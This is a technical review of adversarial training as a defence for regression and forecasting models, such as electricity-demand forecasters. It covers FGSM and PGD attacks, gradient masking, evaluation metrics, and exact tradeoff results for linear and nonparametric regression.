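# Adversarial training as a defence for regression and forecasting models: gains and limits

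## How adversarial training works when the output is a number

Adversarial training is a method of making a predictive model harder to mislead. The developer trains the model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to maximise its error, so that malicious changes to the input do less damage once the model is in use. Most research on the method concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Regression models instead return a number, such as a house price, a steering angle or the output of a wind farm. A forecasting model is a regression model that predicts the values of a series over the next hours or days from its recent history, often together with outside data such as weather reports.

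An attacker can do harm by tampering with a model's inputs, without touching the model itself. For example, a utility may forecast electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and the temperature, and use the forecast to decide which power stations to run. The temperature comes from a sensor or an online weather service, and anyone who tampers with that reading shifts the forecast. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) simulated this in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, using real demand data and neural-network forecasters that were accurate by the usual measure. Changes of a few degrees drove the forecasts far from their original values, which raised simulated operating costs and could lead to load shedding (cutting customers off). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, found consistent weaknesses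 of the same sort in six large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields.

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to a trained model's input. Two other subjects use the same vocabulary but address different problems: data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and generative adversarial networks, which pair a network that produces synthetic data with one that scores how real the data look.

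### The objective and one step of training

A model with weights θ turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). A loss L, usually the squared or absolute difference, measures how far the prediction lies from the recorded answer y, the target. Ordinary training searches for the weights with the smallest average loss. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

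The inner part finds, for each data point, the change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part picks weights that keep the average of those worst losses small. The radius ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each input value to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε. An attack with no other restriction is called norm-bounded, and its altered input need not look like a plausible week of weather. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on image classifiers around this formula, which they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, used it unchanged for regression.

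In practice the developer alternates between the two parts. Each training step takes a small batch of data and attacks it by computing an altered version of each input against the model's current weights. It then computes the loss on the altered inputs with the original targets, adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss, and discards the altered inputs. The next step needs new ones because a change that harms the model's predictions under the old weights may be harmless under the updated ones.

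In an invented example of one training step, a model forecasts demand as 4 megawatts (MW) per degree, and the data contain a day with 30 degrees and a demand of 110 MW. The forecast is 120 MW, which is 10 MW too high. With ε set at 2 degrees, the worst change raises the temperature to 32 degrees, which increases the forecast to 128 MW and the squared error from 100 to 324. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is then 1,152 instead of 600. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight falls from 4 to about 3.88, compared with 3.94 after an ordinary step.

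Repeating this may not solve the min-max problem, because each update treats the altered input as fixed even though the attack depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at an exact worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem's conditions don't hold in their case, because their networks are not differentiable everywhere and their attacks only approximate the worst case, but their training runs still reduced the loss on attacked inputs steadily.

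### Finding the worst input

For linear models the inner maximum has a closed form. A neural network requires a search, and the cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every input value by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The same paper explains why such small changes can have a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output can move by εmn, which grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. If a forecaster takes hundreds of past hours as input, an attacker can make hundreds of small changes that all push the forecast in the same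 direction.

Training on noisy inputs is a poor substitute for adversarial training because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits, their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM-altered images. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

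Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the input back within the radius if a step takes it outside. Attackers often start from a random point inside the radius and keep the best of several runs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This evidence comes from image classifiers, so it is at most suggestive for a demand forecaster.

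Training with PGD takes more compute than training with FGSM, because FGSM takes a single attack step and each extra step requires another gradient computation for every batch. FGSM may be good enough at small ε, where the loss is close to linear and both attacks produce nearly the same perturbed input. At larger ε, a model trained with FGSM can become resistant only to FGSM. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that an image classifier trained with FGSM, without early stopping, ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% after training with ten-step PGD.

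### Weak attacks and flattering results

That result also matters for testing. Testers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so they measure the damage from the attacks they try, and the true worst case is at least that bad. Mądry and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained classifier against three attacks, and its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

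An attack's strength also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker does not. Chen and colleagues tried two black-box methods, training a substitute model on similar data and using its gradients, or querying the forecasting service and estimating the gradient from the answers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise testing with full access even where the real attacker would have less, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

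Full access to a model helps an attacker little if the attack does not suit the defence. Suppose the utility rounds every temperature to a whole degree before forecasting. The gradient with respect to the raw reading is then zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD find no direction to move in and the model appears robust. An attacker can still change the forecast by trying a reading two degrees higher. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and the remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the other two. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial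 Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen more defences, even though their designers had attempted adaptive tests.

The test is probably flawed if one step does more damage than many, if black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones, if random search finds worse inputs than the gradient does, or if the damage stops growing as ε grows. These warning signs apply to regression if "more mistakes" is read as "larger error". Passing these checks does not rule out masking, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual five signs miss some cases.

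### What changes when there is no boundary to cross

A perturbation changes a classifier's answer only if it moves the input across a decision boundary. A regression model has no such boundaries, so any shift in its output raises or lowers the error. *Fre-CW* (2025), a paper on attacking forecasts, points out that even small perturbations matter because forecasts are scored by mean absolute or mean squared error.

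An attack on a regression model can shift the output by a little or a lot, so saying that it succeeded means little without a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines an attack on a regression model as a change to the input that moves the output by at least a chosen minimum. The same model can have an attack success rate of 90% with a low minimum and 20% with a high one.

The attacker's aims also vary in degree. Heinrich and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the error as large as possible, from targeted attacks, which pull the forecast towards a curve the attacker chooses. Between them are semi-targeted attacks, which do as much damage as they can while keeping the forecast within bounds. This helps the attacker because an operator will notice a wildly wrong forecast.

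Choosing the target is harder. Adversarial training pairs the altered input with the old answer, which Goodfellow and colleagues liken to a labeller who "copies labels from nearby points". This is safe for a picture of a cat, because a slightly altered picture still shows a cat. But the right answer in regression usually moves with the input. In the earlier example, the temperature is 30 degrees and demand is 110 MW. We now assume that true demand rises by 4 MW per degree. If someone has falsified the reading to 32, the correct forecast is still 110 MW. If the temperature really is 32 degrees, the correct forecast is 118 MW, and a model trained to answer 110 is wrong. The input is identical in both cases, so training cannot separate them without further information. The model therefore learns a compromise, and its response to temperature becomes flatter as ε increases.

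Nguyen and Raff's main argument in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) is that a regression model's output should be expected to change somewhat under a small perturbation. Many defences for classifiers, including some with mathematical guarantees, assume that the output should not change at all. They say that a penalty that pushes a regression model's sensitivity below that of the true relationship forces it to underfit. Ideally, the developer would penalise only the excess over the true change. Nobody knows the true change, so Nguyen and Raff estimate it from the difference between the targets of neighbouring training points. However, their own tests keep the old target, and they admit in a footnote that the assumption behind this "is not absolutely true". Where a simulator exists, the developer can instead recompute the answer for each altered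 input.

### Two definitions of adversarial risk

Theory needs a name for the quantity that all this training tries to reduce. Standard risk is the expected error on unaltered inputs, and adversarial risk is the expected worst-case error within the radius. But error against what? An observed value y consists of the true function f\*(x), the average outcome for that input, plus noise. That leaves two candidates, written here with squared error:

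$$R_{\text{obs}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)-y\big)^2\Big]\qquad R_{\text{true}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)-f^*(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) tie the choice of error measure to what the attacker knows. Error is measured against the observed value if the attacker sees the outcome, noise included, before choosing the perturbation, and against the true function otherwise. In a hypothetical example, a model matches the true function exactly, the attacker can push its output by 2 units in either direction, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared error against the true function is 4. Against the observed value, it averages 5 if the attacker doesn't know the outcome, because the noise adds its variance of 1. An attacker who knows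 the outcome always pushes the prediction away from it, which gives an error of 3 and a squared error of 9.

For a forecast, error against the true function is the better description, because the outcome does not exist yet when the attacker acts. It also suits theorists who ask how well any method could recover the underlying relationship. Error against the observed value is apt when the attacker can see the answer, as with a road photograph that shows the right steering angle, or when a defender wants a cautious figure. It can also be measured in experiments on real data, whereas f\* is known only in simulations. Peng and Yang show that, with absolute error, the risk against observed values exceeds the risk against f\* by at most the average size of the noise.

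Both definitions use the true output for the unaltered input, so they describe a falsified temperature reading, not a day that was actually warmer. Peng and Yang separately consider the case where the inputs really change and the outcomes change with them.

An attacker doesn't yet have the future values that a model is forecasting, so *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) and Zhang and colleagues both use the model's own unattacked forecast instead and push the output away from it. Measured against the real outcome, this kind of attack will tend to do less damage than one that uses the outcome itself, so errors under the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

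### Three figures for judging a defence

Clean error is the prediction error on unaltered test data. Attacked error is the error on test data altered by an attack, and it means little unless the attack and its radius are stated. A fair assessment of a defence needs both errors, measured with and without the defence, and the increase in error that the attack causes. The following invented figures give the mean absolute error of a demand forecast in MW.

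| Model | Clean error | Attacked error | Increase caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Defence A | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Defence B | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Defence C | 10 | 90 | 80 |

Defence A halves the attacked error and adds 5 MW to the clean error, which many operators would accept. Defence B has by far the smallest increase in error under attack, but only because it hardly reacts to its inputs, and its clean error is three times as large as before. A model that returned the same number every day would score zero in the last column. Defence C lowers the attacked error by 10 MW, entirely because it forecasts better in general. The attack still adds 80 MW, so reporting only the 10 MW reduction would wrongly suggest that the defence gives some protection.

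Ratios make the comparison harder. The attack raises the undefended model's error by 400% and defence C's by 800%, although C has the smaller error in both columns. Zhang and colleagues use such a relative measure and warn that it can overstate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low. They therefore also plot absolute errors over a range of radii.

Clean error alone can also be misleading. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded both kinds of error while a neural network trained on Auto MPG, a small public data set on car fuel consumption. As the error on the training data approached zero, the clean error rose mildly at most, while the attacked error rose much more noticeably. The paper also reports that networks tend to reach their best robustness considerably earlier in training than their best accuracy,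 so a developer who watches only the clean error will probably stop training too late for the best robustness.

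## Linear regression: what can be calculated exactly

Linear regression is the simplest setting for adversarial training because the worst attack on a linear model can be calculated exactly with a formula, without searching for it. The model multiplies each input value, or feature, by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its prediction is x·θ, where x is the list of features and θ is the list of coefficients. Adversarial training makes these coefficients smaller. The attack formula shows why, and with a few more assumptions it also gives the protection gained and the accuracy lost.

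### The worst-case loss

When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, the prediction changes from x·θ to x·θ + δ·θ, so the attacker's whole influence lies in the product δ·θ. Mathematicians call the largest value that this product can reach with a perturbation of size 1 the dual norm of θ, written ‖θ‖\*. A perturbation of size ε can therefore move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖\* in either direction, and the attacker picks the direction that leads away from the target y. The absolute error grows by exactly ε‖θ‖\*, which gives

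$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)\cdot\theta\big)^2=\big(|y-x\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the attack. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the Euclidean length of θ, and the worst perturbation is parallel to θ. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst perturbation moves every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its coefficient. This is the FGSM step, so on a linear model FGSM finds the worst case and PGD cannot improve on it. For the earlier demand example, the formula gives the same error as before, 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 MW.

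Multiplying out the square shows where the shrinkage comes from:

$$(y-x\cdot\theta)^2+2\varepsilon\,|y-x\cdot\theta|\,\|\theta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the coefficients, so training can lower the total by shrinking them, even if the model fits the data slightly worse. The formula holds for any data and any norm. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) extend it to other convex losses, including the absolute error.

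### A worked example

Going from the loss on one data point to the expected loss requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If the features and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero, the error of any linear model is Gaussian too, and its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Writing SR for standard risk and AR for adversarial risk, the average of the three terms is

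$$\mathrm{AR}(\theta)=\mathrm{SR}(\theta)+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$$

*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) gives this formula for any norm. The figures in the following example were calculated for this report using that formula, not taken from a published study.

Suppose that the features are independent with variance 1, the true coefficient vector θ₀ has length 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the attack is ℓ2 with ε = 0.5. If the model's coefficients are cθ₀, its standard risk is 0.25 + (1 − c)². At c = 1 the model has the true coefficients, and its adversarial risk is 0.250 + 0.399 + 0.250 = 0.899. At c = 0.73 the standard risk rises to 0.323, but the two penalty terms fall from 0.399 and 0.250 to 0.331 and 0.133, so the total falls to 0.787. No other value of c gives a noticeably lower total. The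 table repeats the calculation for other radii.

| ε | Best c | Standard risk at best c (0.250 at c = 1) | Adversarial risk at c = 1 | Adversarial risk at best c | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.252 | 0.340 | 0.338 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.264 | 0.512 | 0.493 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.323 | 0.899 | 0.787 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.931 | 2.048 | 1.231 | 40% |

Shrinking the coefficients helps little against weak attacks. It appears to help much more against strong attacks, but only because the model has nearly stopped using its inputs. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.25 with or without an attack, and the best model at ε = 1 does only slightly better under attack. Above ε ≈ 1.12, always predicting zero is the best defence.

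Whether ε = 0.5 is a large perturbation depends on the number of features. An input with 100 standardised features has a typical length of 10, so the perturbation is about 5% of that length. If the 100 true coefficients are all 0.1, their absolute values add up to 10, and an ℓ∞ attacker can do the same damage by moving every feature by 0.05 standard deviations.

The example also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. It measures error against the observed value, which assumes an attacker who sees the noise. With error against the true function, the better measure for forecasts, the adversarial risk is

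$$(1-c)^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon c(1-c)+\varepsilon^2c^2$$

for c between 0 and 1. For any ε below about 0.80 this is smallest at c = 1. At ε = 0.5, shrinking c to 0.73 would raise the adversarial risk from 0.25 to 0.36. The most accurate model is also the most robust one, and the developer should leave the coefficients alone. (This is again an original calculation.) The limit of 0.80 applies to independent features of equal variance, and it can be much lower if the model relies on combinations of features that hardly vary. Even so, in the basic example the whole case for shrinking rests on an attacker who knows the noise.

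### Ridge regression, the lasso and the choice of radius

Statisticians have long shrunk coefficients for a different reason, to stop a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training error, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero. The lasso instead uses the sum of their absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those features from the model.

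Ribeiro and colleagues identify conditions under which adversarial training gives the same coefficients as one of these methods. Every target must be positive, each feature must average zero over the training data, and the coefficients must be small enough to keep every prediction below its target. All the errors y − x·θ are then positive, so the absolute values in the loss have no effect. Because the predictions average zero, the errors average to the mean target whatever the coefficients are. The middle term of the loss becomes 2ε times the mean target times ‖θ‖\*, which penalises only the size of the coefficients. An ℓ2 attack therefore leads to ridge regression and an ℓ∞ attack to the lasso, each with some penalty λ, although there is no simple formula for converting ε into λ. If the conditions on the targets and coefficients fail, the match still holds approximately for features distributed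 symmetrically around zero.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, had compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict disease progression. ℓ∞ training dropped features much as the lasso did. ℓ2 training resembled ridge regression until the radius reached about 0.3, where all ten coefficients collapsed to zero, whereas ridge coefficients only shrink gradually. The 2023 paper gives a formula for the radius at which this happens, so a developer can calculate it from the training data beforehand.

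The similarity to ridge regression also helps with computation. The adversarial loss of a linear model is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) minimises it by solving a series of ridge regressions with updated weights. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analysed a simple gradient method that takes one step per data point, with Gaussian features and an ℓ2 attack. Sabelli found that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best coefficients, whereas such a rate does exist for ordinary least squares on noiseless data. If the training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression.

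Adversarial training stops resembling ridge regression and the lasso when the model has more coefficients than data points. Such a model can usually fit the training data exactly, including the noise, in many different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, below a certain radius, adversarial training produces the exact fit with the smallest dual norm, known as the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression and the lasso only approach an exact fit as their penalty goes to zero.

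A single data point shows why. Let the target be 1, let x have length 1, and let the coefficients be a times x, so that the prediction is a. For a between 0 and 1, the worst-case error under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε is (1 − a) + εa. Raising a by 0.1 removes 0.1 of ordinary error and adds 0.1ε of vulnerability, so the worst-case error is smallest at a = 1, an exact fit, if ε is below 1, and at a = 0 if ε is above 1. A small change in the radius can therefore switch the model from one extreme to the other. Ridge regression would give a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ. With more data points there are intermediate solutions, but the switch to an exact fit is still abrupt, as simulations with 60 data points and 200 features confirmed.

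Below the threshold, the radius does not affect the result. For ℓ2 attacks, ordinary least squares trained by gradient descent from zero also reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, so adversarial training adds nothing. A developer could easily miss this, because training would run normally and the attacked error on the training data would be low. The threshold depends only on the training data and is worth calculating before choosing a radius.

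The interpolator's robustness depends on the attack. When its norm matches the attack, its root-mean-square error under attack exceeds its clean error by at most ε‖θ‖\*. In most of the paper's examples the threshold rose as features were added, which suggests better robustness. When the norms don't match, as with a minimum-ℓ2-norm model under an ℓ∞ attack, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the square root of the number of features. The interpolator can also be less accurate on clean data. In an experiment predicting a wheat trait from 1,000 genetic markers, a well-tuned lasso and well-tuned ℓ∞ training both clearly beat the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator, although the gap closed as the number of markers grew.

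Ribeiro and colleagues also found an advantage over the lasso. To get the lasso's accuracy guarantee, the developer must know how noisy the targets are, because twice the noise calls for twice the penalty. In ℓ∞ adversarial training, the middle term of the loss multiplies the coefficients by the size of the errors, so the penalty rises with the noise automatically. A suitable radius is proportional to

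$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

where p is the number of features, n the number of data points and M a limit on the size of the feature values. The noise level does not appear. With this radius, ℓ∞ training has an error bound of the same order as a lasso tuned with knowledge of the noise, provided that the true relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian. On the wheat data, a radius chosen in this spirit performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the data to test different penalties).

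This rule gives a radius that is good for accuracy, though not necessarily for security, because the bound is on clean error. Increasing the utility's data from 1,000 to 100,000 points divides that radius by ten, but an attacker who could falsify a temperature by 2 degrees can still do so.

### The curve between the two risks

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculated the best possible tradeoff between error on ordinary inputs and error under attack. They assumed independent Gaussian features, a linear true relationship and ℓ2 attacks. For models on the resulting Pareto curve, reducing one error means increasing the other. No method can do better than this curve, however much data or computing power it uses.

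They prove that every model on the curve is a scaled-down copy of the true coefficients. The multiples of θ₀ considered in the worked example therefore cover the whole curve, as c goes from 1 down to 0.73. The same calculation as before gives a standard risk of 0.26 and an adversarial risk of 0.83 at c = 0.9. This achieves 63% of the possible reduction in adversarial risk with 14% of the full increase in standard risk. At c = 0.8, the figures are 94% and 55%. A small departure from the true coefficients barely affects the standard risk, but each further reduction in adversarial risk increases it by more. Someone who cares about both risks should usually choose a model much closer to the true coefficients than the most robust one.

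Developers don't know the true coefficients and have to estimate them, so the risks depend on the ratio n/p, the number of data points per coefficient. Javanmard and colleagues let n and p grow together at a fixed ratio and derived both risks exactly for adversarially trained models. Simulations with 1,000 coefficients matched the theory closely. They fixed the attack at ε = 0.5 and varied the training radius, which gives a separate curve for each ratio. With few data points per coefficient, the curve lies well above the Pareto curve. It moves closer as the ratio grows, and in the limit adversarial training can reach every point on the Pareto curve with a suitable radius, which need not equal the attacker's.

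The ratio of data points to coefficients also determines whether adversarial training increases clean error. With fewer data points than coefficients, training at a small or moderate radius lowered the standard risk as well as the adversarial risk. The improvement was steepest as the ratio approached one. It then weakened, and at ten data points per coefficient the standard risk was almost flat at first and soon rose with the radius. The explanation is the same as for ridge regression. Shrinking the coefficients reduces how much noise the model fits, which helps when data is scarce. With plenty of data, the model fits little noise to begin with, so shrinking mainly moves the coefficients away from their true values.

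Forecasters often have plenty of data. For example, a linear demand model with 20 features and one year of hourly records has 438 records per coefficient. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so these records contain less information than 438 independent ones, but the model probably still has enough data that making it more robust would reduce its accuracy. The opposite holds for the genetic data above, with its thousands of markers.

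As coefficients are added in ordinary least squares, the clean error peaks when their number equals the number of data points and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial training, but the peak moved to a higher ratio of coefficients to data points as ε increased. A model size that avoids the peak under ordinary training may therefore be close to it under adversarial training.

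### When accuracy and robustness agree

Independent features with equal variance are rare in practice. The hourly temperatures in a demand model, for example, move together, so a few combinations of them account for most of the variation. Dohmatob and Scetbon allow any pattern of correlation and any attack norm, but still assume Gaussian features and a linear true relationship. In exchange, their results hold only up to constant factors.

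They show that the most robust model is roughly the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot\theta-x\cdot\theta_0)^2\big]+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$$

For ℓ2 attacks, this shortcut is ridge regression with a penalty of ε². The formula for adversarial risk implies that the shortcut's risk is at most 80% above the optimum, and it can be much closer. In the worked example, the shortcut gives c = 0.8 and an adversarial risk of 0.794, within 1% of the lowest possible risk of 0.787.

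Whether accuracy and robustness trade off depends on how the true coefficients are spread across the directions of variation in the data. Dohmatob and Scetbon rank the independent directions from most to least variable, and assume that the variances and the squared true coefficients both fall as powers of the rank. If the squared coefficients fall faster than 1/rank, their sum stays bounded as the number of features grows. The true model then has a bounded dual norm and is close to the most robust model, so there is no serious trade-off. If they fall at that rate or more slowly, the sum grows without limit. The true model then relies on many directions that hardly vary, which add almost nothing to its accuracy but which an attacker can exploit. A model that ignores these directions is less accurate but far more robust, so the developer has to choose between the two. The paper's simulations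 with 10,000 features showed both cases.

The choice of attack norm can also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 independent features with variance 1 and true coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The Euclidean length of the coefficient vector is only about 1.3, so small ℓ2 perturbations do little harm. But the absolute coefficients add up to about 9.8, so an ℓ∞ attacker who moves each feature by 0.1 can shift the prediction by 0.98, which is large compared with the noiseless output's standard deviation of 1.3. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that in this situation the true model stays vulnerable to attacks whose size shrinks as features are added, while other linear models become almost immune.

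Their claim that robustness is sometimes a "free lunch" appears to contradict Javanmard and colleagues, who always find a trade-off. The results differ because the theory behind the "free lunch" claim ignores constant factors. In the worked example, the true model's adversarial risk is 14% above the optimum, which is no loss under that theory but might matter to an operator.

### An attacker with an average budget

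The attacker so far could change every input by up to ε. A distributional attacker has an average budget instead, and can leave some inputs alone in order to change others by more. Formally, this attacker may replace the distribution of the test data with any other within a given Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. In the version that Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) studied in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, the root mean square of the perturbations must not exceed ε. For linear regression with squared error and an ℓ2 measure of distance, the adversarial risk is

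$$\mathrm{AR}(\theta)=\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2$$

This formula does not require Gaussian data. The risk it gives is always at least as high as under the ordinary attack, because the distributional attacker can concentrate on inputs where the model is already wrong. In the worked example, the true model's adversarial risk is 1.00 instead of 0.90. The best c is 0.71, which lowers the adversarial risk to 0.87 and raises the standard risk to 0.33. The trade-off is therefore about as steep as before.

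The trade-off between standard and adversarial risk vanishes in one classification problem that Mehrabi and colleagues examine. Two classes of data form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres, the features within each cloud are independent with equal variance, and an ℓ2 distributional attacker targets a linear classifier. The same classifier then minimises both risks. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the sign of x·θ, so halving all its coefficients changes none of them. Only the direction of θ matters, and the direction that separates the clouds best is also the hardest to attack. A regression model must also predict the right magnitude, so it cannot shrink its coefficients without affecting its accuracy. Even for classifiers, the trade-off returned when the attacker's budget was measured in another norm.

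Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two kinds of attacker through a family of budgets, which runs from a limit on the mean square of the perturbations to a fixed limit on each one. The fixed limit gives adversarial training. If the attack norm is ℓ∞, the mean-square limit gives the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso designed so that its penalty does not depend on the noise level. The whole family shares this property, which extends the 2023 result on choosing a radius beyond adversarial training. As before, the guarantee concerns clean error. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in general, and to 1/n if only a few true coefficients differ from zero and the features are not too strongly correlated.

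### What depends on the model being linear

In a linear model, a given perturbation shifts the prediction by the same amount at every input. A neural network may be steep at one input and flat at another, so no single dual norm describes its vulnerability. There is still an approximation for small ε, but it fails for larger ε. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a general result that, for sufficiently smooth losses, the adversarial risk exceeds the standard risk by roughly ε times the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For squared error, that gradient is twice the error times the model's slope at that input, so the middle term of the linear formula remains, with the local slope in place of the coefficients. Adversarial training should flatten a network too, but it acts on the slopes around the training inputs and doesn't guarantee flatness elsewhere.

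The exact results carry over less well to flexible models. The equivalence with ridge regression and the lasso, the interpolation threshold and the rule for choosing a radius all depend on the closed-form loss. The Pareto curves also assume that the true relationship is linear, so a linear model with enough data could recover it exactly. A flexible model must also learn the relationship's shape, and Mehrabi and colleagues still saw a trade-off when they fitted a wide network with random first-layer weights to a curved function. A developer therefore can't use c = 0.73, or ten data points per coefficient, as a guide for a network.

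The Gaussian assumption has a limited effect on the adversarial risk. For any distribution of errors, the adversarial risk of a linear model lies between SR + ε²‖θ‖\*² and the value for a distributional attacker with the same norm. For the true model in the worked example, these bounds are 0.50 and 1.00. Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same variance, would give an adversarial risk of 0.85 instead of 0.90.

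The formulas also assume that the attacker can choose a new perturbation for every input, and forecasting breaks this assumption even if the model is linear. If a model uses the past 24 hours of demand as features, each hourly reading appears in 24 successive inputs, first as the latest value and finally as the oldest. An attacker who falsifies the reading once has to keep the same false value in all 24, although the perturbation that most damages one forecast may do no harm to the next, or even improve it. The closed-form loss is therefore an upper limit on the damage to a whole series of forecasts, and the real worst case may be lower.

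## Flexible models: the error that no training can remove

Neural networks and other flexible models can fit relationships of almost any shape, but they must learn the shape from data. Statisticians call this problem nonparametric regression. They assume only that the true function f\* is smooth to some degree, and study how quickly a method's error falls as the amount of data grows. When an attacker can alter the inputs, part of the error remains no matter how much data there is.

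### The limit for every method

A number β describes the smoothness of f\*. If β is at most 1, moving the input by a distance h changes f\* by at most a constant times h^β, so β = 1 means that the slope is limited. If β is 2, the slope also changes at a limited rate. For n data points with d input dimensions, Peng and Yang prove that the lowest achievable adversarial risk is of order

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

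This is a minimax rate, which describes how the best possible method performs on the hardest function of the given smoothness, so it limits every method, with or without adversarial training. "Of order" leaves out constant factors that don't depend on n or ε. The risk here is the squared error against the true function. Peng and Yang assume that the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and cover that range fairly evenly, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of an input's range.

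The second term is the usual error of learning a function from noisy data. It falls as n grows, but slowly if there are many input dimensions, because the same number of points covers the space more thinly. The first term is the effect of the attack, and it does not depend on n. The table shows both terms for β = 1, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, so only the pattern is meaningful.

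| Data points | Learning term | Attack term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
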